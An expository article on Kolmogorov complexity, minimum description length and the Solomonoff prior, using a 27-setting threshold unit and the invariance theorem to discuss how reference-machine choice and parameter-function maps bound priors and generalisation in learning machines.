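# Using minimum description length and Kolmogorov complexity to bound the priors and generalisation of learning machines

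## Functions, parameter settings and description lengths

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Minimum description length (MDL) is a principle for choosing between statistical models, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. Both ideas measure simplicity in bits, and machine learning theorists use them to study why neural networks predict well on new data. A large network can compute a huge range of functions, and many of those that fit its training examples perfectly predict poorly on other data. Training usually finds one that predicts well, so something must favour some functions over others.

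One source of such a preference exists before training starts. A network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and many settings of them compute the same function. Some functions have far more settings than others. Choosing a setting at random gives a prior over functions, in the Bayesian sense of a distribution over hypotheses that precedes any data. If a random setting is likely to compute a simple function, this prior favours simplicity. Description lengths give upper and lower bounds on the fraction of settings that compute each function.

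### A machine with 27 settings

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied the rule that takes each setting of a machine's parameters to the function the machine computes, which they called the parameter-function map. A probability distribution on the settings, such as the one used to initialise a network randomly, induces a distribution on functions. The share of a function f, written P(f), is the probability that a setting drawn from that distribution computes f. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, call the same quantity the a priori probability of f.

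A single threshold unit is enough to show the effect. It takes two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and outputs 1 when w1x1 + w2x2 + b exceeds 0 and 0 otherwise. Each of w1, w2 and b is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives 27 settings. A function from two bits to one bit is a table of four output bits, so there are 16 such functions.

With b = −1, a single weight of 1 only brings the sum up to 0, so the output can be 1 only when both inputs and both weights are 1. The setting with both weights equal to 1 therefore computes AND, and the other eight compute the constant 0. With b = 0, the four settings with no positive weight also compute the constant 0, and the remaining five compute five different functions. With b = 1, the four settings with no negative weight compute the constant 1, and the remaining five again compute five different functions.

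| Function | Settings (each) | Share | Bits, −log₂ P(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 12 | 12/27 | 1.17 |
| Constant 1 | 4 | 4/27 | 2.75 |
| x1; x2; NOT x1; NOT x2; AND; OR; NOR; x1 AND NOT x2; x2 AND NOT x1; x1 implies x2; x2 implies x1 | 1 | 1/27 | 4.75 |
| XOR; XNOR; NAND | 0 | 0 | infinite |

The two constant functions take 16 of the 27 settings. Constant 0 has three times as many as constant 1 only because a sum of exactly 0 gives the output 0, a design detail that does not look like a belief about the world.

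The three missing functions are XOR, XNOR and NAND. XOR is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and XNOR is its opposite. No threshold unit can compute either, whatever its weights. NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1, is missing only because the grid is too coarse. The setting w1 = w2 = −1 with b = 1.5 would compute it, but 1.5 is not a permitted value.

### Code lengths are probabilities

The last column of the table gives each share as a number of bits, which is literally the length of a string of 0s and 1s that a sender could use to transmit that function to a receiver. If several messages follow one another without gaps, the receiver must be able to tell where each ends. A prefix-free code guarantees this because no codeword is the beginning of another.

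The Kraft inequality limits how many short codewords a prefix-free code can have. A prefix-free code with codeword lengths l1, l2, l3 and so on exists if and only if the sum of 2^(−l) over all the codewords is at most 1. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves this geometrically by treating each codeword as the opening binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. The numbers that begin with a codeword of length l fill an interval of length 2^(−l). Two such intervals overlap only if one codeword is a prefix of the other, so the intervals of a prefix-free code are disjoint and their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, if a set of lengths satisfies the inequality, we can place the corresponding intervals side by side from 0, longest first, and read each codeword off the first l binary digits of its interval's starting point.

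Codes and probability distributions are therefore nearly the same thing. Any distribution p has a prefix-free code that gives an item x a codeword of −log₂ p(x) bits, rounded up. Conversely, if a prefix-free code gives an item a codeword of l bits, we can treat 2^(−l) as the item's probability, although these values may sum to less than 1. For the threshold unit, rounding up gives codewords of 2 bits for constant 0, 3 bits for constant 1 and 5 bits for each of the eleven others. The Kraft sum is 23/32, which is less than 1, so a prefix-free code with these lengths exists.

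A sender who transmitted the parameters instead of the function would use more bits. There are 27 equally likely settings, so specifying any one takes log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits. Constant 0 therefore takes 4.75 bits when sent as a setting and 1.17 bits when sent directly. The difference of 3.58 bits is log₂ 12, the number of bits needed to specify which of the twelve settings that produce constant 0 the sender picked. In a real network with millions of parameters, these extra bits can make up most of the message, so a function's share of the settings matters and the size of a parameter file can be misleading.

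### Shortest programs

The code above is tied to one small machine. Kolmogorov complexity replaces it with the most general code available, a programming language. The formal object is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run a description of any other computer and reproduce its output. Call the chosen one U, the reference machine. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, set out the definitions in the form that suits learning machines:

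- K(x), for a string x, is the length in bits of the shortest program p with U(p) = x.
- K(y|x), the conditional complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when U also has x available as an input.
- K(f), for a function f, is the length of the shortest program that outputs f(x) for every input x. It is infinite if no program does so.

A different reference machine changes these values by at most an additive constant, the length of an interpreter. Each of the threshold unit's sixteen functions is a table of only four bits, so that constant outweighs any difference in K between them. K becomes informative when the objects are large.

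The definitions don't specify which bit strings count as programs. On a plain machine, any bit string may be a program, and the machine can detect the blank that follows the last bit. Bédard points out that the blank then acts as a third symbol, which the program's length doesn't count. A prefix-free machine has to determine where a program ends from its bits alone, so no halting program is the beginning of another, and the Kraft inequality applies to programs as it does to codewords. K conventionally denotes prefix-free complexity, which differs from plain complexity by at most O(log n) for strings of n bits.

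No program can compute K, which is a severe drawback. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds some large number B. Writing B into this program takes about 2 log₂ B bits and the rest of the code has a fixed length, so for large enough B the whole program is shorter than B bits. This is a contradiction, because no program of B bits or fewer can print a string whose complexity exceeds B. We can still approximate K from above, since any program that prints x shows that K(x) is at most that program's length. But in general we can't be certain that we have found the shortest such program, because a shorter one that is still running may yet halt and print x.

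### Random programs and the coding theorem

Now treat the universal machine itself as a learning machine, with its program in the role of the parameters. Fill the program tape by flipping a fair coin for each bit the machine reads. A particular program p of length |p| comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so the probability that the machine halts with output x is

m(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p with U(p) = x.

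This is the Solomonoff prior, which plays the part of P(f) for a machine that can compute anything computable. Its probabilities add up to less than 1 because some coin sequences set off computations that never halt, and such an incomplete distribution is called a semi-measure. The definition requires prefix-free programs. On a plain machine, a program can print x and ignore whatever follows, so every continuation of it is another program for x. There are 2^n continuations of length n, each carrying a factor of 2^(−n), so every length adds the same positive amount and the sum is infinite.

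Since the shortest program for x is one term of the sum, m(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)). It might be far larger, if x had enormous numbers of longer programs. Leonid Levin's coding theorem rules this out. There is a constant c, dependent on the reference machine and not on x, such that

K(x) − c ≤ −log₂ m(x) ≤ K(x).

A string that random programs often produce must have a short program. Bédard's proof constructs one with a procedure that runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and keeps a running total of the probability found so far for each output. Each time the total for x passes a new power of 1/2, say 2^−k, the procedure reserves an unused codeword of k + 1 bits for x. The extra bit keeps the Kraft sum of all the reserved codewords within 1, so an unused codeword is always available. In the end x has a codeword of about −log₂ m(x) bits, which a fixed program can decode by repeating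 the procedure.

Shaw and colleagues also give a more general form of the theorem. Let μ be any semi-measure that some program can approximate from below. Then K(x) is at most −log₂ μ(x) plus a constant that depends on μ but not on x. Arguments that use a function's complexity to limit its share of parameter settings start from this inequality.

For the universal machine, the total weight of all programs for x and the weight of the shortest one agree up to a constant factor. This does not hold for learning machines in general. In the threshold unit, all settings have the same length, 4.75 bits, so constant 0 has a large share entirely because many settings produce it.

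The literature also uses "Solomonoff prior" for a version that covers sequences that grow one bit at a time and uses machines that may print forever. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that probability and shortest description do not quite match in that version, even up to a constant.

### Minimum description length

MDL keeps the link between learning and compression and gives up the universal machine. In its oldest form, the two-part code, a sender first describes a hypothesis H and then describes the data D with the help of H. The best hypothesis minimises the total

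L(H) + L(D|H),

where L stands for length in bits. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates it with curve fitting. A polynomial of high degree can pass through every data point, but its many coefficients take many bits to write down. A straight line is cheap to describe and leaves large errors that the sender must then spell out. The shortest total usually belongs to a curve in between.

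The threshold unit is an even simpler example. Suppose sender and receiver both have a list of inputs, and the sender transmits the labels that OR assigns to them. Sending the labels directly takes one bit each. Naming OR takes 4.75 bits, and the receiver can then compute all the labels, so this message is shorter once there are five or more. Constant 1 takes two fewer bits to name, but the sender then has to correct the label every time the input is (0,0).

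If H assigns probabilities to the data, the length of the second part of the message is −log₂ of the probability that H gives to D. The length of the first part is harder to settle, because a hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, and a practitioner who may pick any code can make almost any hypothesis look simple. One remedy is to let L(H) be the length of the shortest program for H, which gives what Grünwald calls ideal MDL. This is unusable because nobody can compute the shortest program, and because on small samples the additive constant makes the choice of hypothesis depend on the programming language's syntax.

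Practical MDL therefore uses only codes whose lengths people can calculate, so it misses some regularities. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, but a code that exploits only digit frequencies would hardly compress them. Any computable description length is an upper bound on K, up to a constant, but Shaw and colleagues stress that the bound can be arbitrarily loose. A short description therefore proves that a function is simple, but a function with no known short description may be simple too.

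Ray Solomonoff (1964), Andrey Kolmogorov (1965) and Gregory Chaitin (1966) arrived at algorithmic complexity independently. By Bédard's account, Solomonoff was seeking a theory of induction, Kolmogorov a measure of information and Chaitin a definition of randomness. Solomonoff's presentation was not fully rigorous, and Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, supplied the missing framework around 1970. Jorma Rissanen coined the term MDL in a 1978 paper. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), that paper also introduced the two-part code for parametric models. Kolmogorov's paper had inspired Rissanen, who did not then know of Solomonoff's. Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a closely related principle, minimum message length, ten years before Rissanen's paper, without knowing of Kolmogorov complexity.

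### What a prior costs a learner

A prior matters because it affects predictions. A Bayesian mixture ξ combines predictors μ1, μ2, μ3 and so on, each of which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes. The predictors have positive weights w1, w2, w3 and so on that sum to at most 1, and ξ assigns to a sequence the weighted sum of their probabilities. To predict the next outcome, ξ conditions on the outcomes so far, which shifts weight towards the predictors that have predicted well.

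Score predictions by log loss: the loss on each outcome is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave it beforehand. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, an even bet costs one bit, and a confident mistake costs a great deal. Because successive conditional probabilities multiply, the cumulative loss on a whole sequence D is simply −log₂ of the probability of D. The inequality on which most of the subject rests now takes one line, as Sterkenburg shows. For any member j,

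ξ(D) ≥ wj μj(D), and therefore −log₂ ξ(D) ≤ −log₂ μj(D) − log₂ wj.

The mixture's cumulative loss exceeds that of any member by at most −log₂ of that member's weight. This limit doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, and it holds for every sequence, whatever the source of the data. Deriving an error rate on fresh, independent samples takes further argument. A member's loss plus −log₂ of its weight is also the length of a two-part code that first names the member and then uses it to encode the data, so the mixture never does worse than the best two-part code with the same weights. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes the case where the weights are proportional to 2^(−K), in which the penalty for not knowing the right model in advance is that model's description length.

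Suppose a Bayesian learner for the threshold unit uses the shares in the table as its prior, and OR produces the labels. The first input is (0,0), with label 0. Of the 27 settings, 18 agree with this label, so the loss is log₂(27/18) = 0.585 bits. The next input is (0,1), with label 1. Only 3 of the 18 agree, so the loss is 2.585 bits. The third input is (1,0), also with label 1, which leaves one of the three settings and adds a loss of 1.585 bits. The total loss is log₂ 27 = 4.755 bits. The only remaining function is OR, so the learner has no further loss.

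If the labels had come from XOR, the first three steps would have been the same. But XOR labels the fourth input, (1,1), as 0, and the learner, which has only OR left, gives that label probability zero. Its loss is then infinite, so there is no guarantee for a function whose share is zero.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

An upper bound on P(f) limits how likely f is before any data are seen. If P(f) is at most 2^(−20), a random setting computes f less than once in a million draws, and a Bayesian learner with this prior cannot single out f without incurring at least 20 bits of loss. Valle Pérez and colleagues use an upper bound on P(f) that falls exponentially as the function's estimated complexity rises. They add that the underlying argument shows what form a bias would take but does not prove that a map is biased.

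A learner can predict f's outputs well even when such a ceiling limits f to a tiny share of the prior. Thousands of other functions may agree with f on nearly every input, and although each has a tiny share too, together they can make up most of the prior. The learner's loss depends on the combined share of all functions that agree with the labels so far, so the learner may never need to distinguish f from the others.

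A lower bound on P(f) limits the cumulative prediction loss of a Bayesian learner whose prior is P. If P(f) is at least 2^(−20), the learner's loss can never exceed that of f by more than 20 bits. When f is always right, the learner can give the true label a probability of one half or less on at most 20 occasions, because each one adds at least one bit to its loss. The bound extends to a network trained by gradient descent, the usual method, only to the extent that this training approximates Bayesian inference, which has to be tested by experiment.

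On the universal machine, a k-bit program for f guarantees that f has a share of at least 2^(−k). Nothing similar holds for an arbitrary learning machine. For example, XOR and NAND have very short programs in any ordinary programming language, but none of the 27 settings computes either function, so their share is zero. To bound a function's share from below in a neural network, one has to exhibit enough settings that compute it.

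## Choosing the reference machine and accounting for the constant

The length of a function's shortest program depends on the reference machine. A function whose shortest program is 120 bits on one universal machine may need 500 bits on another, and there are infinitely many universal machines. Anyone who calls a function simple has to name the machine, and should know how much the length could change on another.

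### The invariance theorem

Take two prefix-free universal machines, A and B. Because B can imitate any computer, some program for B reads a program written for A and carries it out. Such a program is an interpreter. Let a be the length in bits of the shortest one, and let q be the shortest program for a string x on A. If we write the interpreter on B's program tape and q directly after it, B prints x after reading a + |q| bits. Therefore

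K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + a for every x.

The same interpreter works for every x, so a does not depend on x. A b-bit interpreter in the opposite direction gives K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + b. Together, these bounds give the invariance theorem, which states that the two complexities of a string never differ by more than the larger of a and b.

Bédard proves the invariance theorem with a numbered list of all machines. A program for the universal machine starts with the number of the machine to imitate and continues with a program for that machine. If the number has l bits, encoding it so that the universal machine can tell where it ends takes 2l + 1 bits, which is the additive constant.

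The proof assumes that B can run q unchanged, which not every universal machine can do. Bédard's counterexample is a machine that accepts programs only in unary, as a row of 1s whose length encodes the program, so a 20-bit program becomes a row of more than a million 1s. The machine can still compute everything computable, but no additive constant bounds the difference between its program lengths and those of an ordinary machine. A reference machine has to be universal without lengthening programs in this way.

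An additive constant in K becomes a multiplicative factor in prior probability. Every program for x on A turns into a program for x on B once the interpreter stands in front of it, and its weight falls by a factor of 2^a. Summing over all programs for x gives

m_B(x) ≥ 2^(−a) m_A(x).

An interpreter of 10 bits can thus lower a string's prior probability by a factor of about a thousand, and one of 400 bits by a factor of about 10^120. The constant matters much less for log loss over a long sequence. An inequality of the same form holds for the version of the prior that predicts growing sequences, so a learner with B's prior loses at most *a* bits more in total than a learner with A's prior, however long the sequence. Over a million outcomes, 400 bits averages 0.0004 bits per outcome.

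### Choosing the machine after the string

The theorem holds for all strings once two machines are fixed, and Sterkenburg warns that this order matters. With the machines fixed, the difference between the two complexities of a growing sequence stays within the constant, so the difference per symbol shrinks to zero. A constant of 400 bits amounts to 0.4 bits per symbol after a thousand symbols and 0.0004 bits after a million. But if we start from a given string and then pick the machines, the difference can be as large as we like. The same goes for the ratio between the probabilities that two Solomonoff priors give to a string.

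Let s be a string of a million coin flips, which almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself on A. Define B to print s and halt if the program's first bit is 0, and to run the remaining bits as a program for A if it is 1. B is universal and prefix-free, and K_B(s) = 1. For every other string, the shortest program is exactly one bit longer on B than on A. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, describe this trick as burying the complexity of a string inside the machine.

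B can run A's programs with one extra bit, but an interpreter for B on A has to contain s, so it is about a million bits long.

The same construction can reverse a ranking. If x is simpler than y on A, building y into B instead of s gives y a complexity of 1 on B and x a complexity of K_A(x) + 1, so y becomes the simpler string. A less conspicuous machine runs A's programs unchanged, except that it prints y whenever A would print x, and vice versa. This swaps the complexities of x and y and leaves all others the same. The machine has no suspiciously short program that would reveal the swap, though an interpreter between it and A, in either direction, has to specify both strings.

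### Bad universal priors

A poorly chosen reference machine can do lasting damage to a learner that chooses its own actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that picks the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior over computable environments. Their "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI follow almost any chosen rule of behaviour.

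For any computable rule π and small number ε, we can build a prior that makes the agent obey π as long as it expects more than ε from obeying. The new prior gives weight ε/2 to the ordinary prior ξ and weight 1/2 to an environment ν. This environment behaves exactly like ξ while the agent obeys π, but gives zero reward forever after the first disobedience. No observation can therefore lower the relative weight of ν while the agent obeys. Disobedience can bring reward only if ξ is the true environment, which has a relative weight of ε/(1 + ε), so the expected value of disobeying is below ε.

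Translating between this prior's machine and an ordinary one takes very few extra bits. For ε = 1/1000, the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with 10 extra bits. The interpreter in the other direction has to include descriptions of π, ε and the ordinary machine, which take few bits if π is a simple rule such as always doing nothing. So requiring short interpreters does not exclude bad priors of this kind.

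Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Each program on the corresponding machine begins with m arbitrary bits, and a 1 in position k flips the agent's k-th action before the environment responds to it. When averaged over all these prefixes, the observations don't depend on the agent's actions, so every course of action looks equally good. Programs from the ordinary machine need m extra bits on this one, one for each step the agent cares about.

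Pure prediction is safer than acting, because a predictor sees the next outcome whatever it predicted, while an agent with a dogmatic prior never sees what would have happened if it had departed from the policy that prior favours. Leike and Hutter note that when a learner with the Solomonoff prior predicts a computable binary sequence, it makes at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity in errors, so changing the machine adds only a constant number of errors. Most work on neural networks studies supervised learning, which resembles prediction in this respect because the labels arrive whatever the network guesses. The constant can still be too large for the bound to be useful, since a limit of 1,000 errors guarantees nothing about a learner that makes only 500 predictions.

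### A test for rankings

The two inequalities of the invariance theorem give a simple test of whether a ranking depends on the machine. Suppose x is simpler than y on A. On B, the complexity of x is at most K_A(x) + a, and the complexity of y is at least K_A(y) − b. Subtracting gives

K_B(y) − K_B(x) ≥ [K_A(y) − K_A(x)] − (a + b).

If the gap on A exceeds the sum of the two translation constants, x is simpler than y on B as well.

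Let x have a complexity of 120 bits on A and y one of 150, with an interpreter of 400 bits in each direction. The gap is 30 bits and the threshold is 800. On B, the theorem allows x any complexity up to 520 bits and y any complexity up to 550, so either could be simpler by hundreds of bits. Under the prior, the 30-bit gap makes x about a billion times as probable as y on A, but it does not establish which is more probable on B. If y instead had a complexity of 1,000 bits on A, it would have at least 600 on B, while x would still have at most 520, so x would remain simpler. A ranking whose gap does not exceed the threshold may still hold on B, because the constants cover the worst case over all strings.

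The test needs a lower bound on K_A(y). If y comes from a random source, we can get one by counting programs, whereas a failed search for short programs does not give a bound. Fewer than 2^(n−c) programs are shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one in 2^c of the n-bit strings can have such a program. If y is 2,000 coin flips, its complexity is at least 1,980 bits, except with a probability below one in a million. If the other string has a known 120-bit program, the gap is then at least 1,860 bits, which comfortably passes the test.

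The test is useless for small objects. A Boolean function of seven inputs is a table of 128 bits, and a program can always print the table, so the complexities of two such functions can't differ by much more than 128 bits. If the constants add up to 800 bits, no ranking of these functions passes. At ten inputs the table has 1,024 bits, and the first few comparisons become possible. In *LT2C2*, Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), who worked with short binary strings produced by people, call the dependence on the machine negligible for arbitrarily long sequences and a fundamental problem for short ones.

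### Natural and gruesome machines

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) makes the same point against the claim that the Solomonoff prior is objective. Suppose the data are ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever, so a prior based on Python favours another zero. But a universal machine can have the switch from zeros to ones among its basic operations, and on that machine the second program is shorter. Neth calls the first kind of machine "natural" and the second "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. The framework gives no reason to prefer the natural machine.

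Defenders reply that all Solomonoff priors converge. By the invariance theorem, each prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it. After normalisation, which turns the semi-measures into true probability distributions, any two priors therefore agree on which events have probability zero. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that, as the data grow, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event shrinks to zero, except on a set of sequences to which both priors give probability zero. Sterkenburg notes that such sequences exist.

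This result holds in the limit of infinite data, but it doesn't specify how much data is needed before the priors must agree. Neth accepts it for the sake of argument and observes that it doesn't address worries about the short run. The loss inequality limits the learner's total loss in the meantime. If a program of 120 bits on A generates the sequence and the interpreter for A on B takes 400 bits, a learner with B's prior loses at most 520 bits in total, so it gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less at most 520 times. That is about 5% of 10,000 predictions, but over 300 predictions the learner could be wrong every time without violating the bound. The bound also doesn't restrict when the errors occur, so a learner whose prior comes from a gruesome machine can still make one at the ten-millionth bit.

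Neth's own objection is that convergence fails for the priors people can actually use. The Solomonoff prior is not computable, so in practice we have to use a computable approximation. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. We can construct one by computing the prior's prediction at each step and appending a bit whose predicted probability is at most one half. The probability of the growing sequence then at least halves at every step.

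Different computable priors can rule out different sequences. For example, the prior that treats every bit as a fair coin flip gives probability zero to an endless run of zeros, while another computable prior may be certain of it. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover such pairs. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that at least one prior in such a pair must give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement. So two people who approximate Solomonoff's prior on different machines cannot assume that more data will settle their differences. They would need to share assumptions about the data beyond computability.

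### Attempts to tame the constant

One approach is to choose a reference machine too small to contain hidden information. Lambda calculus is a formal language in which every program consists of functions applied to other functions. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) encodes these programs in bits, gives very compact interpreters and derives numerical upper bounds on program size instead of leaving a constant unspecified. According to the website of the IOCCC, a contest for obscure C programs, an interpreter for binary lambda calculus takes 650 bytes (5,200 bits) in C but only 232 bits in binary lambda calculus itself.

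The 232 bits are the length of binary lambda calculus's interpreter for itself, so they are not a translation constant between it and any other language. To compare it with C, we would also need an interpreter for C written in binary lambda calculus, which would have to contain all the rules of C. A short self-interpreter doesn't prove that a language is natural either, because a designer can shorten it to almost nothing by adding an instruction for running another program. The 5,200-bit interpreter in C is better evidence. Because it is written outside the language, its length is an upper bound on how much the language's definition can hide, which is too small for a string of a million coin flips.

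Romano and colleagues gave up universality and designed a language with operations that people plausibly use to find patterns, such as printing and repeating. It can describe every binary string, but it is weak enough that an algorithm can compute the shortest description in polynomial time. The first 40 binary digits of π count as complex in this language, as they would for a person who doesn't recognise them. The choice of language is an explicit hypothesis about human thought that experiments can test, and there is no reason to expect the resulting complexities to hold for other purposes.

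Delahaye and Zenil tested whether different models of computation agree, which they took as a sign of naturalness. They ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and all 256 elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update according to their neighbours. They then ranked short strings by how often each appeared in the output. For strings of three bits, the two rankings matched perfectly after they grouped each string with its mirror image and its complement. But there are only three such groups, and two random rankings of three items agree one time in six. Agreement in ranking also does not determine the size of the constant.

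A more ambitious idea is to weight computers by how easily other computers can emulate them. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, reasoned that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate, and considered a random process in which universal computers keep emulating one another. A stationary distribution of this process would assign a probability to each computer without reference to any particular one, but Müller proved that no such distribution exists on the set of all computers. Restricting the process to a subclass may remove some of the dependence on a reference machine, but then someone has to choose the subclass. Leike and Hutter find the same regress in the proposal to admit only machines with short interpreters to and from a reference machine, since the reference machine still needs a justification.

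*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) calls identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. A modest version of the problem would be to list desirable properties and show that some machine has them all. Sterkenburg (2026) still describes the choice of machine as a main challenge for Solomonoff's theory, and adds that arguments for one particular machine look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias. This seems right, since a researcher who prefers Python to a grue-like language does so because the regularities that are short in Python have turned up often in the past.

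### Time and memory

Real computers stop programs that run too long or use too much memory. Besides lengthening the program, the interpreter takes several steps of B to carry out one step of A and uses memory for its own bookkeeping. A program that just finishes within A's limit may therefore not finish on B under the same limit, and then the inequality K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + a no longer holds.

A post by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, shows that the usual bound on a mixture's prediction loss still holds when the mixture contains only programs within fixed limits of length, time and memory. Switching to another machine raises the bound by the length of the interpreter, provided the new machine has enough extra time and memory to simulate the old one. Goodfire considers the added loss small for most machines in ordinary use. Emulating a machine inside a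 neural network is harder, since some architectures cannot run an interpreter.

The ranking test also changes. Suppose each interpreter slows programs down tenfold, and x has a short program on A that takes a million steps. B needs ten million steps to be sure of running it, and a program for y that takes ten million steps on B takes a hundred million on A. The test therefore has to compare the complexity of x at a million steps with the complexity of y at a hundred million. Changing the step limit this much can greatly change a string's complexity. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom generator may have no short description that finishes within a million steps, but have one of 100 bits that finishes within fifty million.

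### Working rules

A researcher should choose the reference machine before seeing the data. The bound on a mixture's loss holds for any weights that sum to at most 1, so even a strange machine gives a valid bound if chosen in advance, though the bound may be loose. A machine chosen afterwards can give any data set a one-bit description. Sterkenburg makes the related point that, for any computable predictor, one can define a universal machine and resource limits under which it approximates the Solomonoff prior. A researcher can still list eight languages beforehand and later use the best of them, but should then add to the description length the three bits needed to specify which one.

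When two descriptions run on the same machine, the interpreter adds the same length to both and does not affect the comparison. When they run on different machines, each total must include the length of the interpreter and of any libraries and tables that the receiver does not already have, although shared background information can reduce this added length.

A difference in complexity smaller than the constant may not hold on another machine. For a ranking, the relevant threshold is the sum of the constants in both directions. A smaller gap still supports a claim about the machine used, such as that x has a shorter program than y in Python. The exact constants are usually unknown, but the length of any working interpreter is an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. A gap that exceeds the threshold calculated from interpreters that are longer than necessary would therefore also exceed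 the threshold calculated from the shortest ones.

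## Bounding a function's share of parameter settings from above

If many parameter settings compute the same function, we can use that fact to describe the function briefly. A function with no short description therefore cannot have a large share of the parameter settings. The argument requires only that the machine is finite and that a program can simulate it, so it is not specific to neural networks.

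### The derivation

Take a machine whose setting is a string of N bits, with all 2^N settings equally likely. Suppose that it has finitely many possible inputs, so that each function is a finite table. Write K(map) for the length of the shortest program that specifies both the parameter-function map and N. Given that program, a short codeword is enough to recover f:

1. Go through all 2^N settings and work out the table that each one computes.
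2. Count the settings that produce each table and divide by 2^N, which gives P(f) for every f.
3. Build a prefix-free code in which each f has a codeword of log₂ 1/P(f) bits, rounded up.
4. Read the codeword and print the matching table.

The code in step 3 is a Shannon–Fano code, the same construction that gave constant 0 a codeword of 2 bits in the threshold unit. The four instructions are the same for every map, so they take a fixed number of bits, c, which can also absorb the rounding. The instructions, the description of the map and the codeword together form a program for f. Therefore

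K(f) ≤ log₂ 1/P(f) + K(map) + c, or equivalently P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + K(map) + c).

For a network with millions of parameters, step 1 would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. K places no limit on running time, so the inequality still holds, but the proof does not work for versions of K with a realistic time limit.

Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the settings need not be equally likely, as long as their distribution has a short description, since the program has to include it. The result is related to the coding theorem but easier to prove, because every setting yields a function and step 2 always finishes.

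Equivalently, at most 2^(N − K(f) + K(map) + c) of the 2^N settings compute f, so each extra bit of K(f) halves this maximum.

Suppose K(f) = 500, K(map) = 300, N = 1,000 and c is negligible. Then at most 2^800 of the 2^1,000 settings compute f, so its share is at most 2^(−200). If the map's complexity were also negligible, the bound would be 2^(−500). For any function with a complexity of 300 bits or less, this map's bound is 1 or more, so it doesn't restrict the function's share.

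The bound needs the term K(map) because a designer can build a complicated function into the map. A map that sends every setting to f gives f a share of 1, and its description contains a description of f. But the full 300 bits need to be subtracted only in the worst case.

 

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, start from a sharper inequality, P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f|map) + c), where K(f|map) is the complexity of f given the map. In the example, K(f|map) is between about 200 and 500 bits, depending on how much the map helps to describe f. If it doesn't help at all, the limit is 2^(−500).

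Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that K(map) is small for neural networks. A program for the map reads the list of parameters, puts them into the architecture and evaluates the network on every possible input. The program's length grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, n. A typical Boolean function of n inputs has no description much shorter than its table of 2^n bits, so the map's complexity hardly matters when n is large, but it matters a great deal when n is small. With seven inputs, the table has 128 bits, and the inequality excludes nothing unless the description of the map and the decoding instructions together take up less than that, which is about 16 characters of text. Experiments on networks of this size therefore test an extrapolation of the theorem.

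### The form used in practice

Nobody can compute K, and c is unknown. Dingle and colleagues therefore proposed a usable form for input–output maps in general:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK'(x) − b).

Here x is an output of the map. For a neural network, x is the function f and the map's inputs are the parameter settings. K' is a computable estimate of complexity, and the constants a > 0 and b depend on the map but not on x. The authors call this an ansatz, meaning an assumed form, and it does not follow rigorously from the inequality above.

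They usually base K' on the 1976 Lempel–Ziv compression method, which reads the output as a string and counts the distinct patterns it finds. The estimate is this count, averaged over forward and backward readings, times log₂ of the string's length.

The slope a can often be predicted. Dingle and colleagues expect the bound to fall to about 1/M for the most complex output, where M is the number of possible outputs. With b = 0 this gives a ≈ log₂ M / max K'. The default for b is 0, but a small sample of outputs usually gives a better value. They obtained these constants for four maps:

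| Map | Outputs that take half of the inputs | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA sequences of 55 letters to folded structures | under 0.1% | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Parameters of a circadian-rhythm model to concentration curves | 2% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Random noise to trading signals in a financial model | 0.6% | 0.60 | −4.38 |
| Growth rules to plant shapes | 3% | 0.13 | 2.41 |

For RNA, ten extra units of estimated complexity lower the bound by 3.2 bits, a factor of about nine. In the financial model, the negative b raises the bound by a factor of about 21 at every complexity.

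The formula gave all four slopes, while the values of b came from the data. The slope is the better evidence, because a line placed using the highest points in a sample can hardly fail on that same sample. For a fifth map, built from a simple matrix, the formula gave a poor slope, so the slope was fitted to the data instead.

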